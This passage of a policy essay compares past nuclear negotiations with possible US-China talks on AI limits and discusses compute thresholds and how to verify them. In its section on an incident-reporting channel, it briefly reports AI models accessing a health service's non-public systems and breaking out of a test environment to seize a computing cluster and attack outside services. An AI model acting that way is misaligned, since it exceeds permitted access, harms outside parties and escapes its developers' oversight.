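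This is still a good candidate for a missed opening, because both leaders had made serious offers and were still bargaining when Clinton's term ended. Earlier preparation might have helped a little, since a year passed between the promise to halt tests and the general's visit to Washington, but North Korea caused much of that delay. Experts could keep the negotiating records in order for the next administration but could not make the next president want the deal.

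### Replacing New START, 2010–2026

New START gave Washington and Moscow ten years to negotiate a successor, and an extension added another five. They came closest to agreeing on further limits in October 2020. The first Trump administration had wanted a new treaty that included China. With New START due to expire in February 2021, Russia offered to extend it for a year and freeze all its nuclear warheads for the same period, provided Washington added no conditions. American officials liked the freeze but wanted to define what it covered and verify it.

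Nobody could have verified such a freeze quickly, because it would have covered warheads in storage. With better verification tools or an agreed definition, the two sides might have signed a short freeze before the American election two weeks later. But they had talked for only a few months and did not agree on what the freeze was for, so the lack of tools may not have been what prevented a deal. Joe Biden took office in January 2021 and extended New START for five years without a freeze.

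In September 2025, Vladimir Putin made a simpler offer that Russia would stay within the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. Asked about the offer in October, Trump said it sounded like a good idea. The United States never formally accepted it, and on the day the treaty expired Trump turned it down and called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

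Accepting the proposal would have required no negotiating team, since each president only had to order his own forces to stay below a known number. But without inspections, Washington would have depended on satellites and other intelligence, and it would have had to postpone any increase in response to China's build-up. The American government lacked the will to accept rather than the capacity, since these drawbacks were reasons to prefer not to accept and didn't show that it was unable to.

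Better staff might have mattered more for the treaty Trump said he wanted. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked about a future deal. The two governments did not seem to agree on what such a deal would contain.

Albertson (2026), in *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*, finds the American aims unclear. Washington wanted to limit all Russian warheads and delivery systems and to include China, much as the previous two administrations had. It had not said what it would give in return or how the limits would solve its problems. If China joined a treaty with equal ceilings, for instance, it could build up to American and Russian levels. If Washington instead wanted China to stop building, Beijing would demand a great deal in return. If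 the real worry is Russia's threats to its neighbours with shorter-range nuclear weapons, a lower limit would do little to help.

Albertson proposed a short list of measures for the six months:

- continued notice of missile launches;
- a promise not to interfere with each other's satellites;
- a reduced set of New START's notifications;
- an exchange of data twice a year.

He thought officials could agree on these at a single meeting. A small team with clear instructions could have prepared for it, so if both governments had wanted such an agreement, the failure to meet would be due to a lack of staff or of a negotiating position. Neither seems to have wanted one enough to arrange the meeting. On 5 August, when the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) quoted a source as saying there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in offering new initiatives. Russia's envoy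 in Geneva had already blamed Washington for the treaty's end in Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026).

On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that arms control talks should have restarted "yesterday". According to AsiaOne's *Kremlin says Russia-US arms control talks should have resumed 'yesterday'* (2026), he added that they would need long, careful work by experts and that, as far as Moscow knew, China still refused to take part. Kommersant reported that in October he told Russian media Moscow was ready to talk with Washington alone or with Beijing as well. These statements are weak evidence that Russia was ready to bargain in 2026, because Moscow gave up nothing by making them and had refused talks in 2023. The offer to keep the limits is better evidence, although keeping them also suited Moscow, because the United States has more room to add warheads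 to its existing missiles.

The Shenzhen summit in November changed little. Trump, Xi and Putin set no timetable for their dialogue on nuclear risks, and Putin admitted afterwards that their declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China's foreign minister said that working-level officials from the three countries would stay in touch. Ryabkov, who expected no formal talks, acknowledged that the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer, Kommersant reported.

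At the start of December no negotiations were under way. Kimball, writing for the Arms Control Association, wants the five recognised nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces while Washington and Moscow work on a successor to New START. A freeze would again depend mostly on the leaders, but the successor would need negotiators, and Washington has been losing them.

### The talks with Iran, 2026

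On 26 February 2026 Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy, and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, met Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, in Geneva. Oman mediated the talks, which were their third round on Iran's nuclear programme. The Omani foreign minister reported substantial progress and said technical talks would follow the next week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

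Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, argues that Witkoff misunderstood the Iranian offer. Davenport, who works on nonproliferation at the Arms Control Association, used recordings and transcripts of two briefings Witkoff gave reporters. She had not seen the Iranian proposal, but officials who knew its contents described it to her. Under the proposal they described, Iran would stop enriching uranium for several years, then resume on a scale meant to supply research reactors, enriching to at most 20%. It would not stockpile enriched uranium gas, and it would accept broad international inspection. Araghchi later said that Iran had also offered to dilute its uranium enriched to 60%.

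Witkoff's suspicions centred on the Tehran Research Reactor, which makes medical isotopes. He told reporters that Iran was stockpiling the reactor's fuel to turn into weapons material. A bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, which contains 22.5 kilograms of U-235, the isotope used in weapons. Measured against that figure, the amounts Davenport takes from international inspectors' reports show that the reactor's share was small in mid-2025.

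| Material | Amount (kg) | U-235 in it (kg) | Bombs' worth, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel at 20% | 45.5 | 9.1 | 0.4 |
| Gas at up to 20% | 184.1 | 36.8 | 1.6 |
| Gas at up to 60% | 440.9 | 264.5 | 11.8 |

These are upper limits because enrichment always leaves some U-235 behind. The table omits about six tonnes of gas enriched to 5% or less, which would need much more work. Iran would also have had to turn the reactor fuel back into gas before enriching it further, and Israel had destroyed the plant that did this in June 2025. A specialist could have told Witkoff this in a few minutes and pointed out that Iran was offering to dilute the 60% material, which mattered most.

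Davenport thinks this mistake led to others. Because Witkoff believed the reactor was a pretence, he thought Iran was lying when it asked to enrich uranium for research reactors. He offered free American fuel instead, and when Iran refused, he concluded that it only wanted to enrich. Iran has long treated enrichment as a national right, so an experienced diplomat would have expected the refusal. Supplying the fuel would also have required a formal agreement that Congress could block. Witkoff made simpler errors too, such as calling Iran's main enrichment sites "industrial reactors". Davenport believes Witkoff's reports added to Trump's impatience with the talks.

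The American account is that Iran was not serious. *Negotiations Between U.S. and Iran Fail To Yield Conclusive Result* (2026), published by FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Tehran, reports that the United States wanted Iran to dismantle its three main nuclear sites, hand over its enriched uranium and give up enrichment permanently. An Iranian official said Tehran had completely rejected these demands. Witkoff complained, correctly, that a 20% enrichment limit was more than five times the 3.67% allowed by the 2015 deal. He also said Iran had made no effort to discuss its missiles with its neighbours, though he had agreed to leave that subject to countries in the region.

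Expertise would not necessarily have made the offer look better. Andrea Stricker, an analyst at FDD, points out that enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. Iran also wanted up to 30 cascades, or linked groups, of advanced centrifuges. By common estimates of their output, these would have at least five times the enrichment capacity the 2015 deal permitted. Davenport herself judged the offer too weak to prevent Iran from building a weapon. But she saw it as an opening bid, and the two sides had not yet discussed verification in detail.

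She also concedes that Trump had probably decided on war before the Geneva meeting ended, and that only complete Iranian surrender to American demands would likely have stopped the attack. If so, a team of experts in Geneva could not have prevented it that day. They might have done more good earlier, by giving Trump an accurate account of the first two rounds. But his demand for no enrichment at all was a political choice, and Iran had rejected it for years. Although the American team clearly lacked technical staff, there may have been no terms that both governments would have accepted.

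The two governments got another chance on 17 June, when they agreed on the Islamabad memorandum. Pakistan brokered it to halt the war, reopen the Strait of Hormuz and give them 60 days to negotiate nuclear limits. In *Trump's $100 Billion Iran War Mistake*, Kimball (2026) urged Washington to have nonproliferation experts support its negotiators this time. Technical talks began at Bürgenstock, Switzerland, on 21 June, according to a photo caption in Middle East Monitor's *Islamabad's Fragile Bargain* (2026).

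The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a breakthrough, although Trump said back-channel discussions continued (China Daily's *US-Iran pact expires with no breakthrough* (2026)). *Islamabad MoU* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV, listed sanctions and the Strait of Hormuz among the unresolved issues. An interim ceasefire then collapsed. In September Araghchi met Witkoff, still Trump's envoy, and offered to reopen the strait within seven days of an agreement, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran proposes plan to reopen Hormuz within seven days* (2026). By mid-October those talks had also stalled. Al-Monitor reported that Iran's security chief said Washington had not addressed all seven of Iran's conditions. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) described the two countries in November as stuck in a frozen war of rival blockades.

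The summer talks are a poor test of whether expertise would have helped, because little is known about who advised the American team. But by autumn the two sides were arguing about shipping, sanctions and the terms for ending a war, questions that nuclear specialists could not have settled.

### Comparing the causes

| Case | Did acceptable common terms exist? | Main thing missing | Other weaknesses |
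|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive test ban, 1963 | Probably not | Will | Tools, contacts |
| MIRV ban, 1968–70 | Probably not by 1970; unknown in 1968 | Will | A position on MIRVs before testing began |
| North Korean missiles, 2000–01 | Quite possibly | Will, after the change of president | Agreed verification terms |
| One-year warhead freeze, 2020 | Possibly | Agreed definitions and verification tools | Time before the election |
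| New START limits, 2025–26 | Briefly, perhaps | American will | A clear position on the longer treaty |
| Iranian nuclear programme, February 2026 | Unclear | Will | Staff |

A lack of political will was the main problem in most of these cases. The North Korean talks are the best candidate for a missed opening, yet the Americans who conducted them were experienced and well prepared. The shortage of expertise was most obvious in the Iran talks, but even Davenport doubts that experts could have stopped the war at that point. Neither case supports the idea that governments usually miss openings because they lack negotiators.

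Institutional capacity and political will were not always separate. In 1963 uncertain seismology helped politicians who already disliked a test ban. In 2026 Trump relied on an envoy who misread the technical evidence, and a better adviser might have made him a little more patient. These effects are hard to measure because nobody knows how close the leaders in either case were to changing their minds.

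The choice of cases also makes capacity look less important than it may be. Historians write about negotiations that leaders started and then abandoned. If officials had no proposal to show a president who might have been interested, there may have been no talks and no record of a failure. Historians know about the missed chance to make a MIRV proposal in the summer of 1968 only because officials were preparing a different proposal.

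The gaps would also have taken very different amounts of time to fill. Trump could have sent a nuclear physicist to Geneva within days. A position on MIRVs would have taken months of argument with the armed forces, and the seismology of 1963 needed years of research. Only the work on MIRVs and seismology had to begin well before anyone knew whether the other side would bargain.

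## Who would negotiate limits on advanced AI

Neither the United States nor China has publicly appointed anyone to negotiate limits on advanced AI. Both governments employ people who understand parts of the problem, and in September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Finance and trade officials have run most of these contacts. These officials may soon need help, because Donald Trump and Xi Jinping are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

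### The American offices

The State Department has the people who know how to run a negotiation. Its 2025 reorganisation created a Bureau of Emerging Threats, which covers AI along with cyberattacks and weapons in space. DiNanno oversees both the bureau and the remaining arms control staff, so he could put AI specialists and treaty lawyers on the same team. But the bureau is new, and the arms control staff has lost many experienced people.

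The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests advanced models. It opened in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Its scientists could play the role that the nuclear laboratories played during the Iran talks, for example by working out whether a proposed threshold would cover the right models and how a country might evade it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials and AI companies directly. That is about three and a half times what NNSA spent on nuclear verification projects in 2022, though CAISI would have many other jobs.

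The Commerce Department also writes the export controls on AI chips, which China would probably want to bargain over. It tightened them on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A delegation would therefore depend on technical advice from a department with its own policy to defend.

In October Trump announced a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to the Washington Examiner. The task force could settle arguments between departments, as Kissinger's Verification Panel did during SALT, and Clayton's agencies would have to say what they could detect in China. Its early work has concerned American companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six of them had agreed to hire outside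 auditors by 31 December. Good audits would help negotiators, who need to know what American companies are doing before promising to limit it.

### Britain, the other institutes and China

Britain's AI Security Institute, also founded in 2023, is one of the strongest government testing teams and examines some models before companies release them. Britain would not be a party to talks between Washington and Beijing, but its testers could advise the American side or repeat disputed measurements. Seismic stations in other countries did something similar in 1988. Beijing might not accept a close American ally in this role.

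Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and others belong to a network of national AI institutes founded in 2024. Members have tested the same models together, which helps them learn why two teams get different results. IFP wants countries with such institutes to write joint guidelines on the risks of automated AI research and to build the technical capacity for verification. The network does not include China, so it mostly prepares countries that already trust each other, as the partnership on warhead dismantlement does.

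In China, the relevant knowledge is divided among many bodies.

| Chinese body | What it could contribute |
|---|---|
| Vice Premier He Lifeng and the commerce ministry | Authority, and experience of the current contacts with Washington |
| Foreign ministry, including its arms control department | Diplomats who have negotiated on nuclear testing and on weapons at the United Nations |
| Cyberspace Administration | Knowledge of the AI services that companies offer the public, which it regulates |
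| Planning, industry and science ministries | Information on data centres, chips and research programmes |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Researchers from universities and laboratories, as a counterpart to the foreign institutes |
| Armed forces | Information on military uses |

A delegation from the commerce ministry might know little about military AI, just as the Soviet civilians at SALT knew little about their country's missiles. American Treasury officials could have the same problem.

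### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, with diplomats leading the Chinese side. No second round followed. According to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the talks.

This time economic officials led the talks. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The two sides did not discuss chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, which were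 in their eighth round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Xi's state visit ended on 25 September. Within a day both governments had published short statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The statements agree on the main points, which are a dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology, another exchange in or by November, and a channel for incidents, but they use different names for the subject. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both sides had adopted the term. The Chinese text says "AI". Lawyers would have to settle the term before drafting anything, because specialists normally use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people.

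The incident channel has no published rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who would staff it, which incidents count or what should happen after a warning. Two events from the summer show why the definition of an incident matters. In June, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, a model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. In July several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment together, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Washington would probably have had to report both events to Beijing if the channel covered any model that escapes its developer's control, but neither if it covered only harm to the other country.

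Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points to the nuclear risk reduction centres as a model but warns against copying their limitations. Treaties and agreements specify what those centres send. Speed is another difficulty. American and Chinese experts whose unofficial dialogue informs the official one say that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)). Treasury officials could not handle that alone. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported in September that the two armed forces had separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

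On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later they had not announced a separate date for the November exchange. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

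The most specific result comes from a CNBC interview on 20 November, in which Bessent said the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne quotes three versions of this from him: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and no major operation should be launched without a human involved. A commander who ordered an attack and then let drones choose their own targets would break the first rule, might break the second and would satisfy the third.

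According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks recorded the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. In 2024, by contrast, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. Even public texts can be ambiguous, however. Washington and Moscow never agreed on what "central storage" meant in their 1991 nuclear initiatives.

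Putting economic officials in charge has some advantages. They meet often, and Bessent and He both have access to their leaders. But a trade dispute could stop the AI talks too. In July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear consultations because of American arms sales to Taiwan, an unrelated issue. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want regular contact between the two countries before an emergency. That contact would be easier to maintain if working-level specialists had their own meetings.

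### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

American negotiators could ask government laboratories about warheads. Most of the equivalent knowledge about AI belongs to companies, which have the models, the test results, the incident records and most of the people who can interpret them. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that the leading AI laboratories can now change global security faster than governments can write rules.

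A delegation would therefore need company engineers as advisers, and those engineers would have a stake in the result. A company that is ahead in automating its own research, for example, would lose more from a limit on automation than from one on the size of data centres. Governments have dealt with advisers who had a stake before. American chemical manufacturers advised on the inspection rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped test them at their plants, but they made ordinary chemicals, not the weapons that the convention banned.

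Leaders also have less direct control over AI than over nuclear weapons. In 1991 George H. W. Bush could take bombers off alert by giving an order. Trump cannot simply order a private company to stop a training run, so he might need a new law to carry out an agreement. Xi has more power over Chinese companies, which makes it easier for him both to keep a promise and to break one secretly.

A limit on missiles mainly affects the armed forces, but a limit on the chips or models behind AI could affect civilian users such as hospitals, banks and software companies. The commerce, energy and treasury departments would then all want a say, which would widen the domestic debate. Negotiators could reduce this problem by limiting only certain kinds of research inside the leading companies and leaving existing products alone.

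AI also changes faster than diplomats have usually worked. IFP cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles roughly every seven months. Over *t* months, that length would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/7). The table applies this growth rate to three nuclear timetables, for a model that can do a one-hour task at the start of each.

| Past timetable | Months | Task length at the end |
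|---|---|---|
| From Nixon's inauguration to the first SALT session | 10 | 2.7 hours |
| New START, from the agreement to negotiate to entry into force | 22 | 8.8 hours |
| START, from the resumption of talks in March 1985 to signature in July 1991 | 76 | About 1,850 hours |

The trend may not last six years, and the last figure is only an illustration. But even in ten months, the time spent preparing for SALT, a threshold based on what models could do at the start would become badly out of date. An AI delegation would need authority to agree on both the limits and how to revise them, and its technical staff would have to keep working after the signing.

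### Proposals for preparing early

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in a joint letter to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. They argued that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that being able to pace it would help.

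IFP examined these claims and found the evidence uneven. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while a simple forecast by the research organisation METR predicts that AI will do over 99% of the tasks by 2032. Nobody knows how much this would speed up progress. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its recent models had moved above the earlier trend, but independent tests by Epoch AI showed no acceleration as of August. The risks are even harder to measure. IFP nevertheless supports preparing, partly because a frightened public might otherwise push politicians into crude policies such as a ban on data centres.

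It gives "pacing" a narrower meaning than the letter does. Officials would specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research or useful applications. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. This approach would be easier to negotiate than a general pause because each side would know in advance what triggers the restraint, though the two governments would have to agree on the thresholds.

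IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on managing rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare verification measures together. These tasks resemble the work of the Geneva seismologists, who designed a monitoring system long before governments agreed on a treaty. Both go well beyond anything the two governments have announced, apart from Bessent's hope of exchanging testing practices.

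Shaw and colleagues argue that decisions about whether and how to release an advanced model can directly affect the danger from weapons of mass destruction. If so, governments would need to negotiate before a weapon appears, and their negotiators would need to understand how companies decide to release models.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, for American law rather than a treaty. Leading companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and allow evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would protect the companies it is supposed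 to control (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

Sacks may be right about the commercial effect, but such a law would make a delegation's job easier. The United States could offer China a restraint that American companies had already tried, and evaluators inside those companies could confirm that the companies were complying. The ninety-day waiting period would not by itself give diplomats enough time, since Nixon's government took more than three times as long to prepare for SALT.

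### The case against negotiating with China

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants AI arms control because China would gain from it. Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

They expect China to cheat. American courts enforce treaties, so American companies would mostly obey, while the Communist Party could make sure Chinese companies did not. They see the same pattern in Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War and in Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They also think China is behind in building advanced models and the chips to run them, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. Sedensky reports that Trump has made a similar point when rejecting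 calls for a slowdown.

They next object that inspectors cannot count AI as they would weapons, because the same model can write a legal brief or help with a cyberattack without any change in an inventory. Computing power, model files, skilled people and electricity are what matter, and in their view none of these is suitable for inspections or ceilings. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of the article. As a warning, they cite Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology and trained people, some of whom went on to work on weapons. They fear that Chinese proposals for a world AI organisation could spread American technology in the same way.

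Some propose that the United States and its allies, instead of negotiating, deny China chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud services and expertise, and develop AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the West's advantage in these areas could last five to ten years.

The argument that a pause would help China catch up is strong, but it depends on the terms. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and both countries stop a certain kind of research for three months. The lead stays at six months if both comply and neither learns from the other, but falls to three if only the Americans comply. It can also shrink without cheating if Chinese companies spend the pause copying models that American companies have already released. This is a realistic worry, since Dodge and Hochberg believe that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on the outputs of Western ones. An American delegation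 would need to address it before agreeing to any pause.

Their historical examples are less convincing. They acknowledge that other countries knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond, so better inspections would not have solved the problem. The Soviet Union and Russia did violate agreements, and one Russian missile led the United States to leave the INF Treaty in 2019. But inspectors had earlier watched the Soviet Union destroy an entire class of missiles under that treaty.

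To enforce export controls, the alternative Dodge and Hochberg favor, officials have to know where chips go and who uses them, which is much of what they would need to verify a limit on computing power. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe Chinese companies renting restricted chips through the cloud, and smuggling through Singapore. These leaks suggest that a treaty would be hard to enforce, but they also weaken the case for relying on export controls. IFP recommends both tightening chip controls to preserve the American lead and preparing for talks.

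Some former American officials told the South China Morning Post that Washington would also learn about China's progress and weaknesses from talks, according to Chow. Chinese officials would also learn about American weaknesses in the same meetings. Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on who attends and what they may discuss, which is a reason to send well-briefed specialists.

The strongest objection concerns verification. If nobody can detect a secret training run, a country that cheats gains an advantage, and diplomatic skill would not make the agreement safe. Whether such runs can be detected is a technical question, though Dodge and Hochberg treat it as settled. To answer it, governments need staff and research that they would rather not fund.

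### Whether preparation commits a government

Opponents could still worry that a negotiating office would seek agreements for their own sake. ACDA's history gives them some support, since its staff pushed the Non-Proliferation Treaty through a reluctant government. Technical talks can also raise expectations, and the 1958 conference of experts raised them in Moscow.

But preparation has often led to nothing. Leaders who did not want an agreement easily ignored their own experts. The United States kept testing nuclear weapons for sixteen years while its seismologists helped prepare for a ban.

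Preparation also helps a government tell a good offer from a bad one. If Beijing proposed a pause next month, American officials would have to work out whether China could evade it and which American companies it would hurt most. A president without that analysis might accept weak terms for the sake of a summit, or reject good ones out of caution.

American officials can prepare for talks by writing options papers, studying verification and training staff without telling China anything. Joint guidelines or shared tests would be riskier because they would reveal more, and Beijing might read them as a promise to accept limits. The two sides could reduce the risk of misunderstanding by stating in writing, before the work begins, that neither has agreed to any limit.

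### The first weeks after a decision to talk

Suppose Trump and Xi announce in Miami that they will negotiate limits on AI systems that automate AI research. Trump would have to choose a chief negotiator within days and give that person enough rank to speak for the government. Bessent could open the talks, but as treasury secretary he could not spend months in Geneva. Someone in Washington would also have to take charge of the delegation's instructions.

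In the second week, the intelligence agencies would estimate how much computing power China has and how far its companies have automated their research. CAISI would collect the same information about American companies. Officials would then write an options paper, and the departments would argue over it, probably about chip exports first. By the fifth or sixth week, the president could approve instructions for an exploratory session, if the departments moved far faster than they did in 1969.

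| What the delegation would need | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chief negotiator | Bessent, for the present contacts | A full-time negotiator |
| Backstopping group | The White House task force | A public mandate to prepare for talks |
| Diplomats and treaty lawyers | State Department staff | Many of those with experience |
| Technical advisers | CAISI, with possible help from Britain | Secure funding, and staff to spare for months of talks |
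| Estimate of Chinese AI | Intelligence agencies | Better collection and analysis, in IFP's view |
| Facts about American companies | Voluntary tests and company disclosures | Completed audits and a legal duty to share information |
| Options paper | Proposals from outside government | A published government position, and perhaps any position |
| Shared definitions | Two short statements from September | An agreed name for the technology |
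| Contacts in Beijing | He Lifeng and the trade consultations | Named technical counterparts |

The government could close some of these gaps within weeks by bringing in outside experts, much as ACDA borrowed physicists from universities. Company employees are harder to recruit. American law allows temporary "special government employees" to work up to 130 days a year, but it generally bars them from matters in which they have a financial interest. Many AI researchers own shares in their employers, so they would have to sell the shares, get a waiver or advise from outside the delegation.

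An options paper on AI would take longer to write than the one Nixon's officials produced on missiles, which took months even though the armed forces had been counting missiles for a decade. The AI paper would first have to define what counts as automating research. One company may use AI to write most of its code while people still choose every experiment. Another may let AI choose the experiments but run only a few. If the departments have not decided which of these to limit, the delegation will have to ask its Chinese counterparts to wait.

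## What an early AI agreement could verify

A first agreement between Washington and Beijing could let both keep improving AI. In Daley's test case, each government would only have to declare its companies' training runs above an agreed size before they started, and let the other side monitor them. In a training run, thousands of chips adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Specialists measure a run's size by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

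AI companies, cloud providers and data centre operators would keep records in a form that shows whether anyone has altered them. A joint technical body would compare the records with inventories of chips, and ask for a visit if the two did not match. Daley thinks the deal would appeal only to governments that doubt a short lead in AI would last, because a government that expected to win permanently would rather hide its progress.

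### What each side would have to show

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, break the verification of AI rules into four claims. For the agreement above, they would look roughly like this:

| Claim | What the other side would check |
|---|---|
| The declared runs happened as described | Whether the records match what the chips did |
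| The declared runs followed the rules | Whether their size and the monitoring were as agreed |
| The declared data centres did no other large runs | Whether known work accounts for nearly all the chips' time |
| There are no hidden data centres | Missing chips, unexplained power use, intelligence reports |

A government that wanted to cheat would do so on whichever claim was hardest to check. Perfect records from declared data centres would be of little use if nobody looked for undeclared ones.

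The two governments would also need counting rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that an agreement has to name the chip types it covers, and can set its threshold as either a total number of operations or a processing speed. A total can be ambiguous because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run that needs 10^25 operations may therefore use 1.5 × 10^25, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). If the negotiators did not say which figure counts, the two sides could disagree by 50% about an honest declaration.

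### How big a run of 10^26 operations is

Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recounts. Suppose the agreement used the same threshold, and that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice:

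10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A company could therefore finish the run in 100 days with about 29,000 chips. This assumes each chip runs at about 40% of the theoretical maximum speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, for the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use in training. Newer chips and less precise arithmetic considerably reduce the number of chips needed.

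| Chip and arithmetic | Operations a second in practice | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 40% of maximum | 4 × 10^14 | 29,000 |
| B200, 16-bit, 40% of maximum | 9 × 10^14 | 13,000 |
| B200, 8-bit, 50% of maximum | 2.25 × 10^15 | 5,100 |

An inspector who found 6,000 chips in a warehouse would need to know what kind of chips they were before deciding whether they mattered. Negotiators would also have to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

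29,000 chips is no longer many by the standards of the leading companies. Baker and colleagues wrote that the largest projects were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. A cluster of 200,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks, so inspectors who came once a month might miss the whole run. Daley similarly argues that if monitors discover a forbidden run only after the company has finished and copied the model, the discovery is informative but comes too late to serve as a warning.

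### Why the threshold would have to change

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computation used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. If that rate has held since Biden signed his executive order in October 2023, the largest training runs now use at least 64 times as much computation as they did then. A threshold of 10^26 operations, which once covered almost nothing, could now cover a lot of routine work, and monitors might want to raise it.

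Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which 1,100 H100s could do in 100 days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven by itself.

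A fixed threshold would gradually cover too many ordinary projects and miss more of the dangerous ones. The two governments could review the threshold every few months, but each review would be a small negotiation in which the leading company had the most to lose.

Developers also use a great deal of computation after the main training run. Some of it is further training, such as rewarding the model for solving problems. If a company spent 6 × 10^25 operations on the main run and the same amount on further training, it would have to declare the model only if the agreement added the two together. A model can also do better on hard questions by computing for longer before it answers, which no training threshold would cover. Daley still thinks large training runs are worth monitoring for now because they need so many chips and so much power, but he expects that governments will have to change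 what they monitor as the technology changes.

### The methods that could be ready first

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each verification method would take to design and put into use.

| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Satellites, spies and whistleblowers | Under 1 year |
| A register of AI chips, their owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors who count the chips in data centres | Under 1 year |
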